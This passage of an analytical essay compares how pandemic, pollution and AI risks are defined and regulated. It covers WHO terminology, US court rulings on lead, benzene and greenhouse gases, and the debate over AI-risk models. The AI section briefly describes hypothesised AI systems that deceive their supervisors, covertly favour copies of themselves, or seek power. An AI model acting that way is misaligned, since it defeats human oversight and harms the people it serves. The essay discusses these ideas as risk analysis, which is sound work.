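Some of this delay came from disputed evidence, which a better definition of "airborne" would not have settled. In March 2020 a singer with symptoms attended a choir practice in Washington State, and as many as 52 of the 60 other people there became ill. The outbreak suggested that the virus could spread through the air of a room. But the singers had also sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, so a sceptic could still attribute the infections to droplets and touch. Researchers also found it hard to recover live virus from air.

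Some of the delay came from disagreement over the word "airborne". Suppose two experts agree that people often catch a virus by inhaling tiny particles from someone a metre away, but seldom catch it from someone down the corridor. An aerosol scientist may call the virus airborne because the particles float in the air. An infection-control specialist may disagree because, unlike measles, it seldom spreads over long distances. They disagree only about what the word means. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* acknowledges that specialists in different fields used the term differently, which may have contributed to the confusion.

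It is hard to say how many weeks or months each cause added, but their relative importance probably differed from one precaution to another. Suppose a school thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a virus spreads through room air, and that opening the windows would prevent ten infections if it does and none if it doesn't. Opening them prevents two infections on average but makes the classrooms colder. The school can make that choice without proof or an agreed definition of "airborne". Anyone who delayed such advice until the dispute was over waited for more precision and certainty than the decision required.

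Respirators were a harder choice because they were scarce in early 2020. Giving one to every nurse could leave too few for those treating the sickest patients, so the strength of the evidence mattered more. The definition probably caused delay here too, because under hospital rules, calling the virus airborne meant adopting the full set of airborne precautions, which was much more expensive than the set for droplets.

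Until June 2020, WHO did not advise the general public to wear masks where the virus was spreading. Disagreement over the meaning of "airborne" can't explain much of that delay, since even a simple cloth mask catches large droplets, which WHO already considered the main danger.

In its 2024 report, WHO proposed new terms after consulting public health agencies and experts from several disciplines. According to RT Magazine, a trade publication for respiratory therapists, the report replaces the division between droplets and aerosols with a single term, "infectious respiratory particles", which covers a continuous range of sizes. The report distinguishes two routes of infection. In "airborne transmission", a person inhales the particles, from any distance. In "direct deposition", the particles land on the person's mouth, nose or eyes.

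Under the new terms, the virus that people inhale from a metre away is airborne, so the two experts would have to give the same answer. But the terms don't determine which precautions to take. Nearly every respiratory virus can probably spread by inhalation to some extent, and a hospital can't take the same precautions for a common cold as for measles. It still needs a rule for which diseases require respirators, and whoever writes it has to weigh the risk against the cost.

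### The "pandemic emergency"

The *International Health Regulations* are the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks and WHO issues alerts. Until 2025, the highest alert under them was a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no legal force under the regulations.

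Governments adopted amendments in June 2024 that created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an international emergency caused by a communicable disease must meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
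- It requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

*WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), a report from North Macedonia's news agency MIA, dates the new rules to 19 September 2025.

This definition avoids the main fault of phase 6, because a mild virus that spread everywhere would not meet the second condition. The words "high risk" also allow WHO to declare an emergency before hospitals are full. But the definition fails the clarity test, because someone who foresaw every infection and every closed shop would still have to decide what counts as "substantial" disruption and "high" risk. The 2009 influenza could be a borderline case, since the early reports from Mexico were alarming but the later ones were not.

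The regulations leave borderline cases to WHO's director-general, who decides after hearing a committee of experts. A definition can work this way if countries trust the person who applies it, but the United States did not. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports that the country formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. It complained that their wording was vague and broad, but objected mainly that they threatened its right to set its own health policy. Italy also rejected them, according to 9Colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*.

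A more exact definition, such as one that specified a number of hospital beds, would not remove the American objection about sovereignty, because the objection is to WHO influencing a country's health policy. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* reports that the latest push to amend the regulations came from the United States itself, which preferred amending them to negotiating a new treaty. Countries then proposed or endorsed more than 300 amendments but adopted far fewer.

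### Measuring epidemics without the word "pandemic"

Epidemiologists can estimate the risk of severe epidemics without deciding which ones count as pandemics. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) measures each epidemic by its *intensity*, the deaths per thousand people worldwide per year. For example, an epidemic that killed 8 million of the world's 8 billion people over two years would have an intensity of 0.5. The paper then estimates how often epidemics exceed each intensity, which gives a curve much like an engineer's risk curve.

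Researchers collected records of 395 epidemics that occurred between 1600 and 1945, including 182 with known durations and death tolls. At the upper end of their curve relating an epidemic's intensity to its likelihood, a tenfold increase in intensity reduces the likelihood only to about a fifth. They combined this curve with the number of epidemics that began each year from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how often severe epidemics should now occur.

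| Event of at least this intensity | Deaths per thousand people per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, from recorded deaths to mid-2021 | 0.33 | 129 years |
| COVID-19, if no precautions had made it eight times as deadly | 2.63 | 523 years |
| The influenza of 1918–1920 | 5.7 | 877 years |

If the risk is the same every year, an average interval of 129 years means a 54 percent chance of at least one such epidemic in a century. For the second row, the chance is 17 percent. Marani and colleagues calculated that it would rise to 44 percent if new diseases emerged three times as often, an increase they considered consistent with recent trends.

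These figures are less certain than they look. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) revised the three intervals, which the paper originally gave as 59, 209 and 400 years. The interval for an epidemic like that of 1918 rose from 400 to 877 years, far outside the original margin of error of 332 to 489 years. This change would remove the justification for a programme that is worth its cost only if such epidemics come at least once every 500 years.

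The records have other weaknesses. Marani and colleagues tested their curve by varying the intensity of each epidemic by up to 50 percent in either direction. But estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 20 to 100 million, and they used 32 million, so the true number could lie well outside the range they tested. They left out epidemics that ended because of vaccines or effective treatments, and everything after 1945, to study how diseases behave without modern medicine. A vaccine might make future epidemics less intense than the curve suggests. Intensity also understates slow epidemics, since a disease that kills 10 million people in ten years scores a tenth as much as one that kills as many in a year.

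The method still requires some definitions. The team had to decide where one epidemic ended and the next began, and they merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, such as several outbreaks of plague in Europe. Counting these separately would have given more epidemics with fewer deaths in each. But other researchers can see this choice, change it and recalculate the curve.

A health ministry can use such a curve to decide how much to spend on laboratories, spare hospital beds and protective equipment. It needs only the general prediction that severe epidemics will recur, because these help against many diseases. Before 2009 much of the world's planning was for bird flu, and even Doshi accepted that the plans would have helped if the H1N1 virus had been severe. But officials who declare an emergency and hospital managers who hand out respirators need exact terms, because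 they must decide on a particular day whether a rule applies.

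## What courts have required before a risk could be regulated

Some companies and states have challenged safety rules in court by arguing that the government never defined the danger. The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollutants from new vehicles if they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2009 the EPA issued an *endangerment finding*, a formal conclusion that greenhouse gases met this standard, and then set emission limits for cars and light trucks.

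Texas and other states sued, arguing that the finding was arbitrary because EPA had failed to "define", "measure" or "quantify" the concentration at which greenhouse gases endanger people, the rate or type of climate change that would do so, or the risks themselves. Texas argued that without a line between safe and dangerous climate change, the finding was only a "subjective conviction". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012).

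The judges agreed that EPA had given no numerical threshold, but held that the Act did not require one. In their view, danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so EPA could act on "a lesser risk of greater harm", "a greater risk of lesser harm", or anything in between. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected loss as a 10 percent chance of losing 100. Neither the 1.5 °C limit nor any single probability or size of harm can therefore mark the point where danger begins.

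The D.C. Circuit also described Texas's demand as "no more than a specialized version" of industry's complaint that the science was too uncertain. This is less convincing, because Texas wanted a definition as well as better estimates. More research could improve the estimates but could not determine how much harm counts as danger.

On uncertainty, the judges followed the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Under that decision, EPA could refuse to act because of uncertainty only if the uncertainty was so profound that the agency could not make a reasoned judgment about whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming. American law thus accepts something like the sceptics' third premise, that a claim nobody can assess gives no reason to act, but only when ignorance is nearly total. EPA knew much more than that, including that climate models could reproduce the recent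 warming only when they included human emissions.

EPA had defined the hazard exactly but set no threshold for danger. It named six gases and expressed each as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. For the permit rules that followed, the Act did set thresholds, requiring permits for factories and other sites that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Millions of sites exceeded those figures for greenhouse gases, so EPA raised the threshold to 75,000 or 100,000 tons for the first permits. Some AI statutes use numerical thresholds similarly.

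The court ruled that EPA was allowed to make the finding, not that the finding was correct. Judges in such cases give an agency "an extreme degree of deference" when it evaluates scientific data, and they do not reweigh the evidence themselves.

### Lead in petrol

The court took its account of danger from the D.C. Circuit's earlier decision on leaded petrol, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Manufacturers had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines run more efficiently, and by the 1970s cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health.

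EPA first looked for a concentration of airborne lead below which the air would be safe. It gave up because people also absorb lead from food, and some children from old paint, in amounts that vary greatly. Everyone had between 10 and 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and symptoms of poisoning could appear at 50 to 60. If lead from the air adds 15, someone who starts at 10 probably notices nothing, but someone who starts at 40 rises to 55 and may fall ill.

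EPA instead asked whether airborne lead added enough to people's total exposure to matter. It concluded that emissions from leaded petrol presented "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children. It ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. "Significant" is about as vague as "danger", but a refiner could easily calculate whether it met the limit.

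Manufacturers of the additives argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel set EPA's rules aside, with one dissent, but the full court restored them by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes unharmed, and that Congress wanted EPA to act before the harm occurred. In 1977 Congress adopted the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which made it even harder to insist on proof of harm.

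### Benzene at 10 parts per million

Four years after the lead case, the US Supreme Court struck down a rule on benzene, a hazard whose definition nobody disputed. Benzene is a single chemical, and it causes leukaemia in some people who breathe enough of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency responsible for safety at work, had tried to lower the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

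OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any exposure to a cancer-causing chemical to be safe, so it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. But its evidence of leukaemia came mainly from workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm. It had little evidence of harm at 10 ppm and did not estimate how many workers would fall ill at that level.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a "safe" workplace need not be risk-free. Before tightening its 10 ppm limit on workplace exposure to benzene, which can cause leukaemia, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at that level more likely than not posed a significant risk, and that a lower limit would reduce it. OSHA had not made the required finding about exposure at 10 ppm, and defining benzene or leukaemia more precisely would not have supplied it.

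Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples instead of defining it. He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider it significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour that contains benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these chances, which differ by a factor of a million, and allowed it to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. A rough estimate could therefore have been enough if it was clearly on the significant side of the line.

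Only four of the nine justices shared this reasoning. William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given OSHA too little guidance, particularly in telling it to protect workers "to the extent feasible". He objected to imprecision in the statute, not in the prediction about benzene. Thurgood Marshall and three other dissenters replied that the data could not support a precise estimate, and that demanding one would make workers bear the risk of medical uncertainty. OSHA later produced an estimate and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 ppm.

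### Hormones in beef

The European Communities, as the European Union was then known at the World Trade Organization (WTO), banned meat from cattle treated with any of six hormones to make them grow faster. The United States and Canada complained that the ban broke a WTO agreement requiring countries to base food safety measures on a risk assessment. In January 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled against the Europeans.

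The Europeans had submitted studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer. The Appellate Body accepted that these showed a general risk, but found them not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand", because they examined the hormones in general, while the ban concerned the small residues left in meat from treated cattle. Reports that had looked at residues generally concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. The Europeans answered that some farmers would misuse them. The Appellate Body agreed that a country could take misuse into account, but found that the Europeans had not assessed that risk.

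One scientist, George Lucier, estimated that about one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating meat that contained oestrogen used to promote growth. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because he had not based it on studies of the residues in the meat. The estimate was precise and described a clear event, but little evidence supported it.

The Appellate Body also rejected a requirement much like the one Texas later proposed. It held that the agreement did not require an assessment to establish a minimum size of risk, and that a country could rely on a minority of respected scientists. A separate provision allowed countries to take temporary measures while the evidence was insufficient, as long as they looked for more. The Europeans did not rely on it because they were defending a permanent ban.

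### Why two measures survived and two failed

| Case | What the government defined | Evidence about the exposure in question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, 1976 | One additive, with no safe level in the air | How far car emissions added to people's exposure | Upheld |
| Benzene, 1980 | One chemical and a limit of 1 ppm | Little at the existing level of 10 ppm | Struck down |
| Hormones, 1998 | Six named hormones | No adequate study showing a risk from residues in treated meat | Ruled unlawful |
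| Greenhouse gases, 2012 | Six named gases, with no dangerous level | Observed warming and projected harm from continuing emissions | Upheld |

Whether these four measures survived depended on evidence about the exposures they would prevent, not on how precisely the risk was defined. EPA had such evidence and won twice without drawing a line between safe and dangerous exposure. OSHA and the Europeans lacked it and lost, even though they knew exactly which substances they wanted to restrict and OSHA also had a numerical limit.

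"Oestrogen can cause cancer" is clear, but it doesn't give the probability that eating a steak will cause cancer. Estimating that probability requires knowing how much of the hormone remains in the steak and what that amount does in the body. OSHA similarly needed to show how evidence from high exposures applied at 10 ppm. In terms of the risk triplet, both regulators had described part of the scenario and the damage but had not adequately supported a probability for the exposure they wanted to prevent.

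The wording of the laws also affected the outcomes. The phrase "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" allows an agency to rely on a forecast, and if Congress had used it for workplaces, OSHA would have had a better chance of winning. But wording can't explain the whole difference, because EPA had interpreted "endanger" in the lead case as "a significant risk of harm", almost the same standard that Stevens applied to benzene.

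Some of the difference comes from the judges. The lead and benzene cases were each decided by one vote, and the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to EPA's scientists, while the Supreme Court was less willing to accept OSHA's assumptions. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they give little support to the view that a government must define exactly where danger begins before it may act.

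### Pielke on the threshold for endangerment

In August 2025 EPA proposed to withdraw the 2009 finding, partly because it now considered climate science too uncertain. It relied on a report by five scientists for the Department of Energy. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued in *What is the Scientific Threshold for GHG Endangerment?* that this report supported the finding. The scientists accepted that emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide and that carbon dioxide has a warming influence. He thought this was enough under the Clean Air Act.

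Pielke argued that "endangerment" is a legal concept with a low threshold. It means a risk of harm, and the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles sets no minimum for either the risk or the harm. Elsewhere the Act refers to an "imminent and substantial endangerment", so Congress could have set a higher threshold for vehicles. He concluded that no possible scientific report could justify overturning the endangerment finding.

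That conclusion goes too far. A "warming influence" is not yet a harm, and the judges in 2012 also had evidence of effects on extreme weather, food production and coastal areas. If research somehow showed that the warming would hurt nobody, EPA would surely have a reason to reconsider.

A reader of Pielke's essay objected that oxygen would also meet this standard, since it feeds wildfires. If almost everything counts as endangering the public, regulators can't use that test to choose what to restrict. But EPA required a significant risk in the lead case, which would exclude trivial dangers. Under the Act, EPA must also consider cost and available technology when it sets vehicle limits, so a finding of danger does not determine how strict those limits must be.

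### The 2026 rescission

EPA dropped the scientific argument from its final rule of 12 February 2026, which rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed all the agency's greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) presents the rescission and repeal as following the "best reading" of the Clean Air Act. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* (2026) suggests that EPA expected the scientific argument to be vulnerable in court. The National Academy of Sciences had disputed it, and a judge had found that the Department of Energy broke federal law when it set up the group behind the report.

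EPA's main argument is about the meaning of "air pollution". *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations, Rescinds Endangerment Finding* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that EPA now takes the phrase to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. Smog would qualify, but greenhouse gases would not, because they do their damage by changing the global climate. The dispute is about an ambiguous phrase rather than the level at which danger begins. If EPA is right, the statute's section on vehicles does not cover global warming, however severe.

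In support, EPA argues that American vehicles contribute too little to the harm, that the 2009 finding should have considered costs, and that Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide such an important question. It also calls the limits futile because, according to its modelling, even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have at most a trivial ("de minimis") effect on global temperature and sea level.

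The science in the futility argument concerns *e*, the share of the expected loss that a measure removes, not the size or likelihood of the loss. Removing even a thousandth of a $10 trillion loss is worth $10 billion. Whether that justifies a measure depends on its cost. Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026) reports EPA's claim that the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit held that neither the cost of regulation nor its effectiveness is relevant to whether a pollutant endangers the public.

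The health and environmental groups that sued argue that the repeal violates the Clean Air Act and the law governing how agencies make rules. In April 2026, such groups and 24 state attorneys general also asked EPA to reconsider the repeal. They objected that the agency had relied on technical analyses done after the public comment period had closed, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

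The biggest obstacle to EPA's rescission of its endangerment finding is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act's definition of "air pollutant" covers "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe". EPA replies that the decision only stopped it from excluding greenhouse gases from that definition, and did not require it to regulate them. Few critics find this reply convincing. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls EPA's attempts to get round the decision "wholly unpersuasive", because the justices held outright that EPA may regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. Its writer sympathises with EPA's reading of the Act and once drafted a brief arguing that it does not authorise climate regulation.

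EPA also relies on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. But The Volokh Conspiracy points out that Chief Justice John Roberts expressly left earlier decisions about the meaning of statutes in place.

The Supreme Court could still reverse its 2007 decision. Nilsen (2026) reports in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* that all five justices in the majority have left, while three of the four dissenters remain and three more conservatives have joined them. Judges have disagreed about the Clean Air Act before. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit called EPA's interpretation "unambiguously correct", but in 2014 the Supreme Court rejected part of it in a case about permits for factories and power plants.

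The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, and the challenges are now before the D.C. Circuit. On 5 October the court refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal during the case. It also refused to pause the case while EPA considered the petitions, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The parties have 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments, so the judges have not yet ruled on what "air pollution" means.

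A lawyer for one of the environmental groups told Nilsen that the litigation would take a few years. If the Supreme Court accepts EPA's reading, only Congress will be able to restore the agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases, however strong the evidence of harm becomes. Pielke had recommended that Congress settle the matter by adding a section on greenhouse gases to the Act, as it once did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

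## Whether AI risk is held to a stricter standard

In 2012 an American appeals court let the EPA act against greenhouse gases without specifying the level at which warming becomes dangerous. Some critics want more than that from people who warn about superintelligent AI, either a formal model of the catastrophe or a probability that a doubter can check. Defenders of the warnings call this a double standard.

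### Cowen's demand for a model

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee AI's effects either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He still favoured research on keeping AI systems aligned with what people want, and had funded some of it.

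A few weeks later, Cowen made a more definite request, asking Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, to build a formal model. Hendrycks had argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans, and he put the chance of doom above 80 percent. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, notes that biology and economics are full of such models. Cowen wanted this one to reflect that people keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so selection should at first favour pleasing ones. He also wanted it to include the kind of contract that economists study between employers and workers, in which rewards depend on results, because people can offer such contracts to AIs.

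In May Cowen broadened his demand on the podcast EconTalk. The forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him. For COVID-19 and climate change, he said, anyone can look at the models, decide whether they like them and see them tested against data. For AI, he had asked well-informed people for a model of how the world is supposed to end, and after 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". According to the episode's description, which he reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thinks people worried about AI are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he described his demand as one for "traditional peer review and formal modeling".

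Cowen's demand for a model is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism, because a model won't help if nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He also predicted in the March essay, without giving a model, that the good from AI would "considerably outweigh the bad".

### Attempts to supply one

Models of AI catastrophe existed before Cowen spoke, if a chain of probabilities counts as a model. In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe into premises. The premises are roughly that people will build AI systems that can plan, that some of these will seek power in ways nobody intended, and that people will not be able to recover. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) project uses a similar chain, in which some probabilities can come from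 more detailed models.

Small differences at each step greatly change the result of such a chain. Six steps at 60 percent each give about 5 percent, while six at 80 percent give 26 percent and six at 90 percent give 53 percent. One reader of the forum post also objected that such a chain requires every step to happen, which may not suit a disaster that could arrive by several routes. Three independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a combined chance of about 14 percent.

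In his prize competition entry *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI out of human control. He warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. For example, if three equally credible models give 0.1, 1 and 30 percent, the average is about 10 percent, although two of the three put the risk at 1 percent or less. The average is still the right figure for choosing a protective measure by its expected benefit, because the third model may be the true one.

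Cowen wanted an economist's model, which would derive the steps from the incentives of laboratories, regulators and AI systems, whereas a chain of probabilities only records how likely someone thinks each step is. A reader came closer with a simple simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AIs' skill at deception exceeds people's ability to supervise them. He sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

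Later that year, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) built a formal model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, in which firms use AI to make both their products and more AI. Some machines shift production towards making more machines like themselves, at the expense of what people consume. If owners can see exactly what each machine does, they can get rid of the self-promoting ones. If they can't, those machines make every efficient arrangement unstable, and the only stable outcome of competition reduces human consumption to catastrophically low levels. The mechanism depends on whether owners can inspect their machines and doesn't require a definition of superintelligence.

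After seeing an earlier draft, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), "We finally have a model of some of these claims", and listed the assumptions he would change. Costs might rise as the machines multiplied. People could offer the machines better contracts, whereas in the draft, as he understood it, they could only destroy a bad machine if they detected it. Selfish machines might also prey on other machines instead of on people. These objections address the content of the claim, which is the discussion he had asked for.

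Philosophers have since examined the evolutionary argument in an academic journal. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that a competitive market would favour selfish AIs while intelligent people do the selecting, but they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs that reproduced unsupervised could be gravely dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) adds that natural selection is at least a proven way of producing selfish creatures, while the argument that AIs with almost any goal would seek power rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. Economists have also continued to study the risk, including Jakub Growiec, whose paper on existential risk and economic growth Pethokoukis discusses in *The economics of AI apocalypse*.

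A critic writing as titotal found that the model behind *AI 2027* gives about 40 percent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which the length of task that AI can complete becomes infinite within a couple of years, even if it starts at a few nanoseconds. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, whatever the starting length. The critic also found a simple curve that fitted the past data just as well but gave drastically different predictions.

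Cowen took this as proof that he had been right to ask for peer review. It partly supports him, since nobody could have found the fault if the forecast had been only a verbal claim that progress will speed up, and a referee might have found it before publication. But titotal found it without a journal, because the model was public. The model also failed to make the forecast more reliable, because the data were not enough to distinguish its curve from others.

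### Narayanan and Kapoor on unreliable probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on guesses about the probability of extinction. They reason that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people can't simply reject. They accept that people may make such guesses in private or as an academic exercise.

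They see three ways to justify a probability. An insurer uses past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can combine past cases with theory. Thousands of small asteroid impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics indicates how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. They argue that AI has no comparable cases and no theory, which leaves only the third way, personal judgment. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

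A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that her estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet the two differ on so few questions, and by so little, that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which was better under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

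This is a strong argument against treating any one figure as a measurement. It applies to other rare disasters too, since no forecaster has a long record on events like the influenza of 1918. The difference is that epidemiologists can extrapolate from hundreds of smaller epidemics, and astronomers from small asteroids. Even so, the epidemiologists' estimate of the interval between disasters like the 1918 influenza more than doubled after a correction.

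Whether the figures are reliable enough to act on depends on the policy. A measure that removes half of the risk and costs a tenth as much as the catastrophe would has an action threshold of 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 percent. None of the figures above reaches it. If the measure costs a thousandth as much, the threshold is 0.2 percent, and both medians exceed it, as does the lower end of the experts' range. The lower end of the superforecasters' range was close to zero, so some superforecasters would still reject the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a threshold is useless if the figures compared with it are only feelings. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgment, with no better basis, that the risk is below the threshold.

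They answer that the burden is unequal because the people who want restrictions are asking others to give something up. That is reasonable for expensive restrictions, but their own recommendation is much stricter. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". If p is close to zero, e × p × L is close to zero too, so a measure can pass only if it costs almost nothing or has other benefits that cover its cost. Few flood barriers or vaccine stockpiles would pass that test. One reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

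The same reader noticed that the essay calls restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). This doesn't contradict the rest of the essay, because people can sometimes tell that a measure raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But the claim still concerns an event with no past cases and no theory, and it needs as much support as the opposite claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to how such forecasts define their terms. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity by graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think reveal little about whether a machine could even do someone's job. This definition made the question precise enough to settle, but only by leaving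 out most of what people wanted to know.

### Isolated demands for rigour

The writer Scott Alexander uses "isolated demands for rigor" to mean strict standards that people apply only when it suits them. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), he imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief who argues that nothing stays the same from one day to the next, so the rancher's cow is no longer the cow he bought. Heraclitus still expects the bank to return his own money next week. The argument may be good philosophy, but he applies it only when it benefits him. Alexander's test is whether someone would apply the same demand to everything else he believes.

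The manuscript *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) holds misaligned superintelligence to a stricter standard than job loss. It divides AI risks into observable ones, which it says deserve attention now, and speculative ones, which it says do not. It classes job loss as observable, citing more than 300 million jobs "at risk", and misaligned superintelligence as speculative, because nobody has observed it. But the jobs figure is also a forecast, since jobs at risk have not yet been lost.

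Cowen's case is less clear. He asks for models of AI catastrophe but not of AI's benefits, which looks selective. He also joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and people in the industry in signing a statement that Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* summarises. The signatories agree that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, with great wealth and large-scale job losses as possible results. That prediction is about as loosely worded as most warnings of catastrophe. But Cowen welcomed a model when one appeared, instead of raising the standard as someone who only wanted an excuse would have done.

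In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen's March essay, Alexander instead accuses Cowen of reasoning that the situation is completely uncertain and therefore everything will be fine. He looks for a better argument in the essay by trying three readings of it on an imagined case, in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

On one reading, disasters that kill everyone are so rare that only strong evidence should worry us. Alexander answers that the rate depends on what we count. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, but by his count about a dozen human-like species each disappeared after a more intelligent one arose from it. On another reading, extinction is one possibility among a hundred and so has a 1 percent chance, but anyone can change that figure by listing more possibilities. On a third,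 anything unproven has no chance of happening. Alexander recalls that some doctors reasoned this way in early 2020, when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people.

These replies rebut the sentences he quotes. Cowen's remark that every scenario is distant also doesn't answer a general warning, because thirty distant scenarios with a 1 percent chance each can add up to 30 percent. But Cowen spends much of his essay arguing, without relying on uncertainty, that the world is about to change whatever Americans do, that China would otherwise take the lead, and that AI could help with other dangers. These claims are about the downsides of holding back, which belong in C, and someone can accept them without thinking that AI is safe.

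Alexander makes his own mistake when he writes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Someone who knew nothing about AI would then give 50 percent each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities can't total more than 100 percent, but these total 150. Knowing nothing about AI is no more a reason to give a high probability than a low one.

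### Climate, pandemics and AI compared

Cowen chose climate change and COVID-19 for his comparison, and both can show whether he is asking for more from AI.

| Question | Climate change | Pandemics | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard measured? | Yes: gas concentrations and temperatures | Yes, once an outbreak begins | In part: particular abilities and kinds of misbehaviour |
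| Is the harm defined? | "Dangerous" is not, but many kinds of damage are | Deaths are, but the severity of a "pandemic" was disputed | Extinction is, but "catastrophe" and "loss of control" are not |
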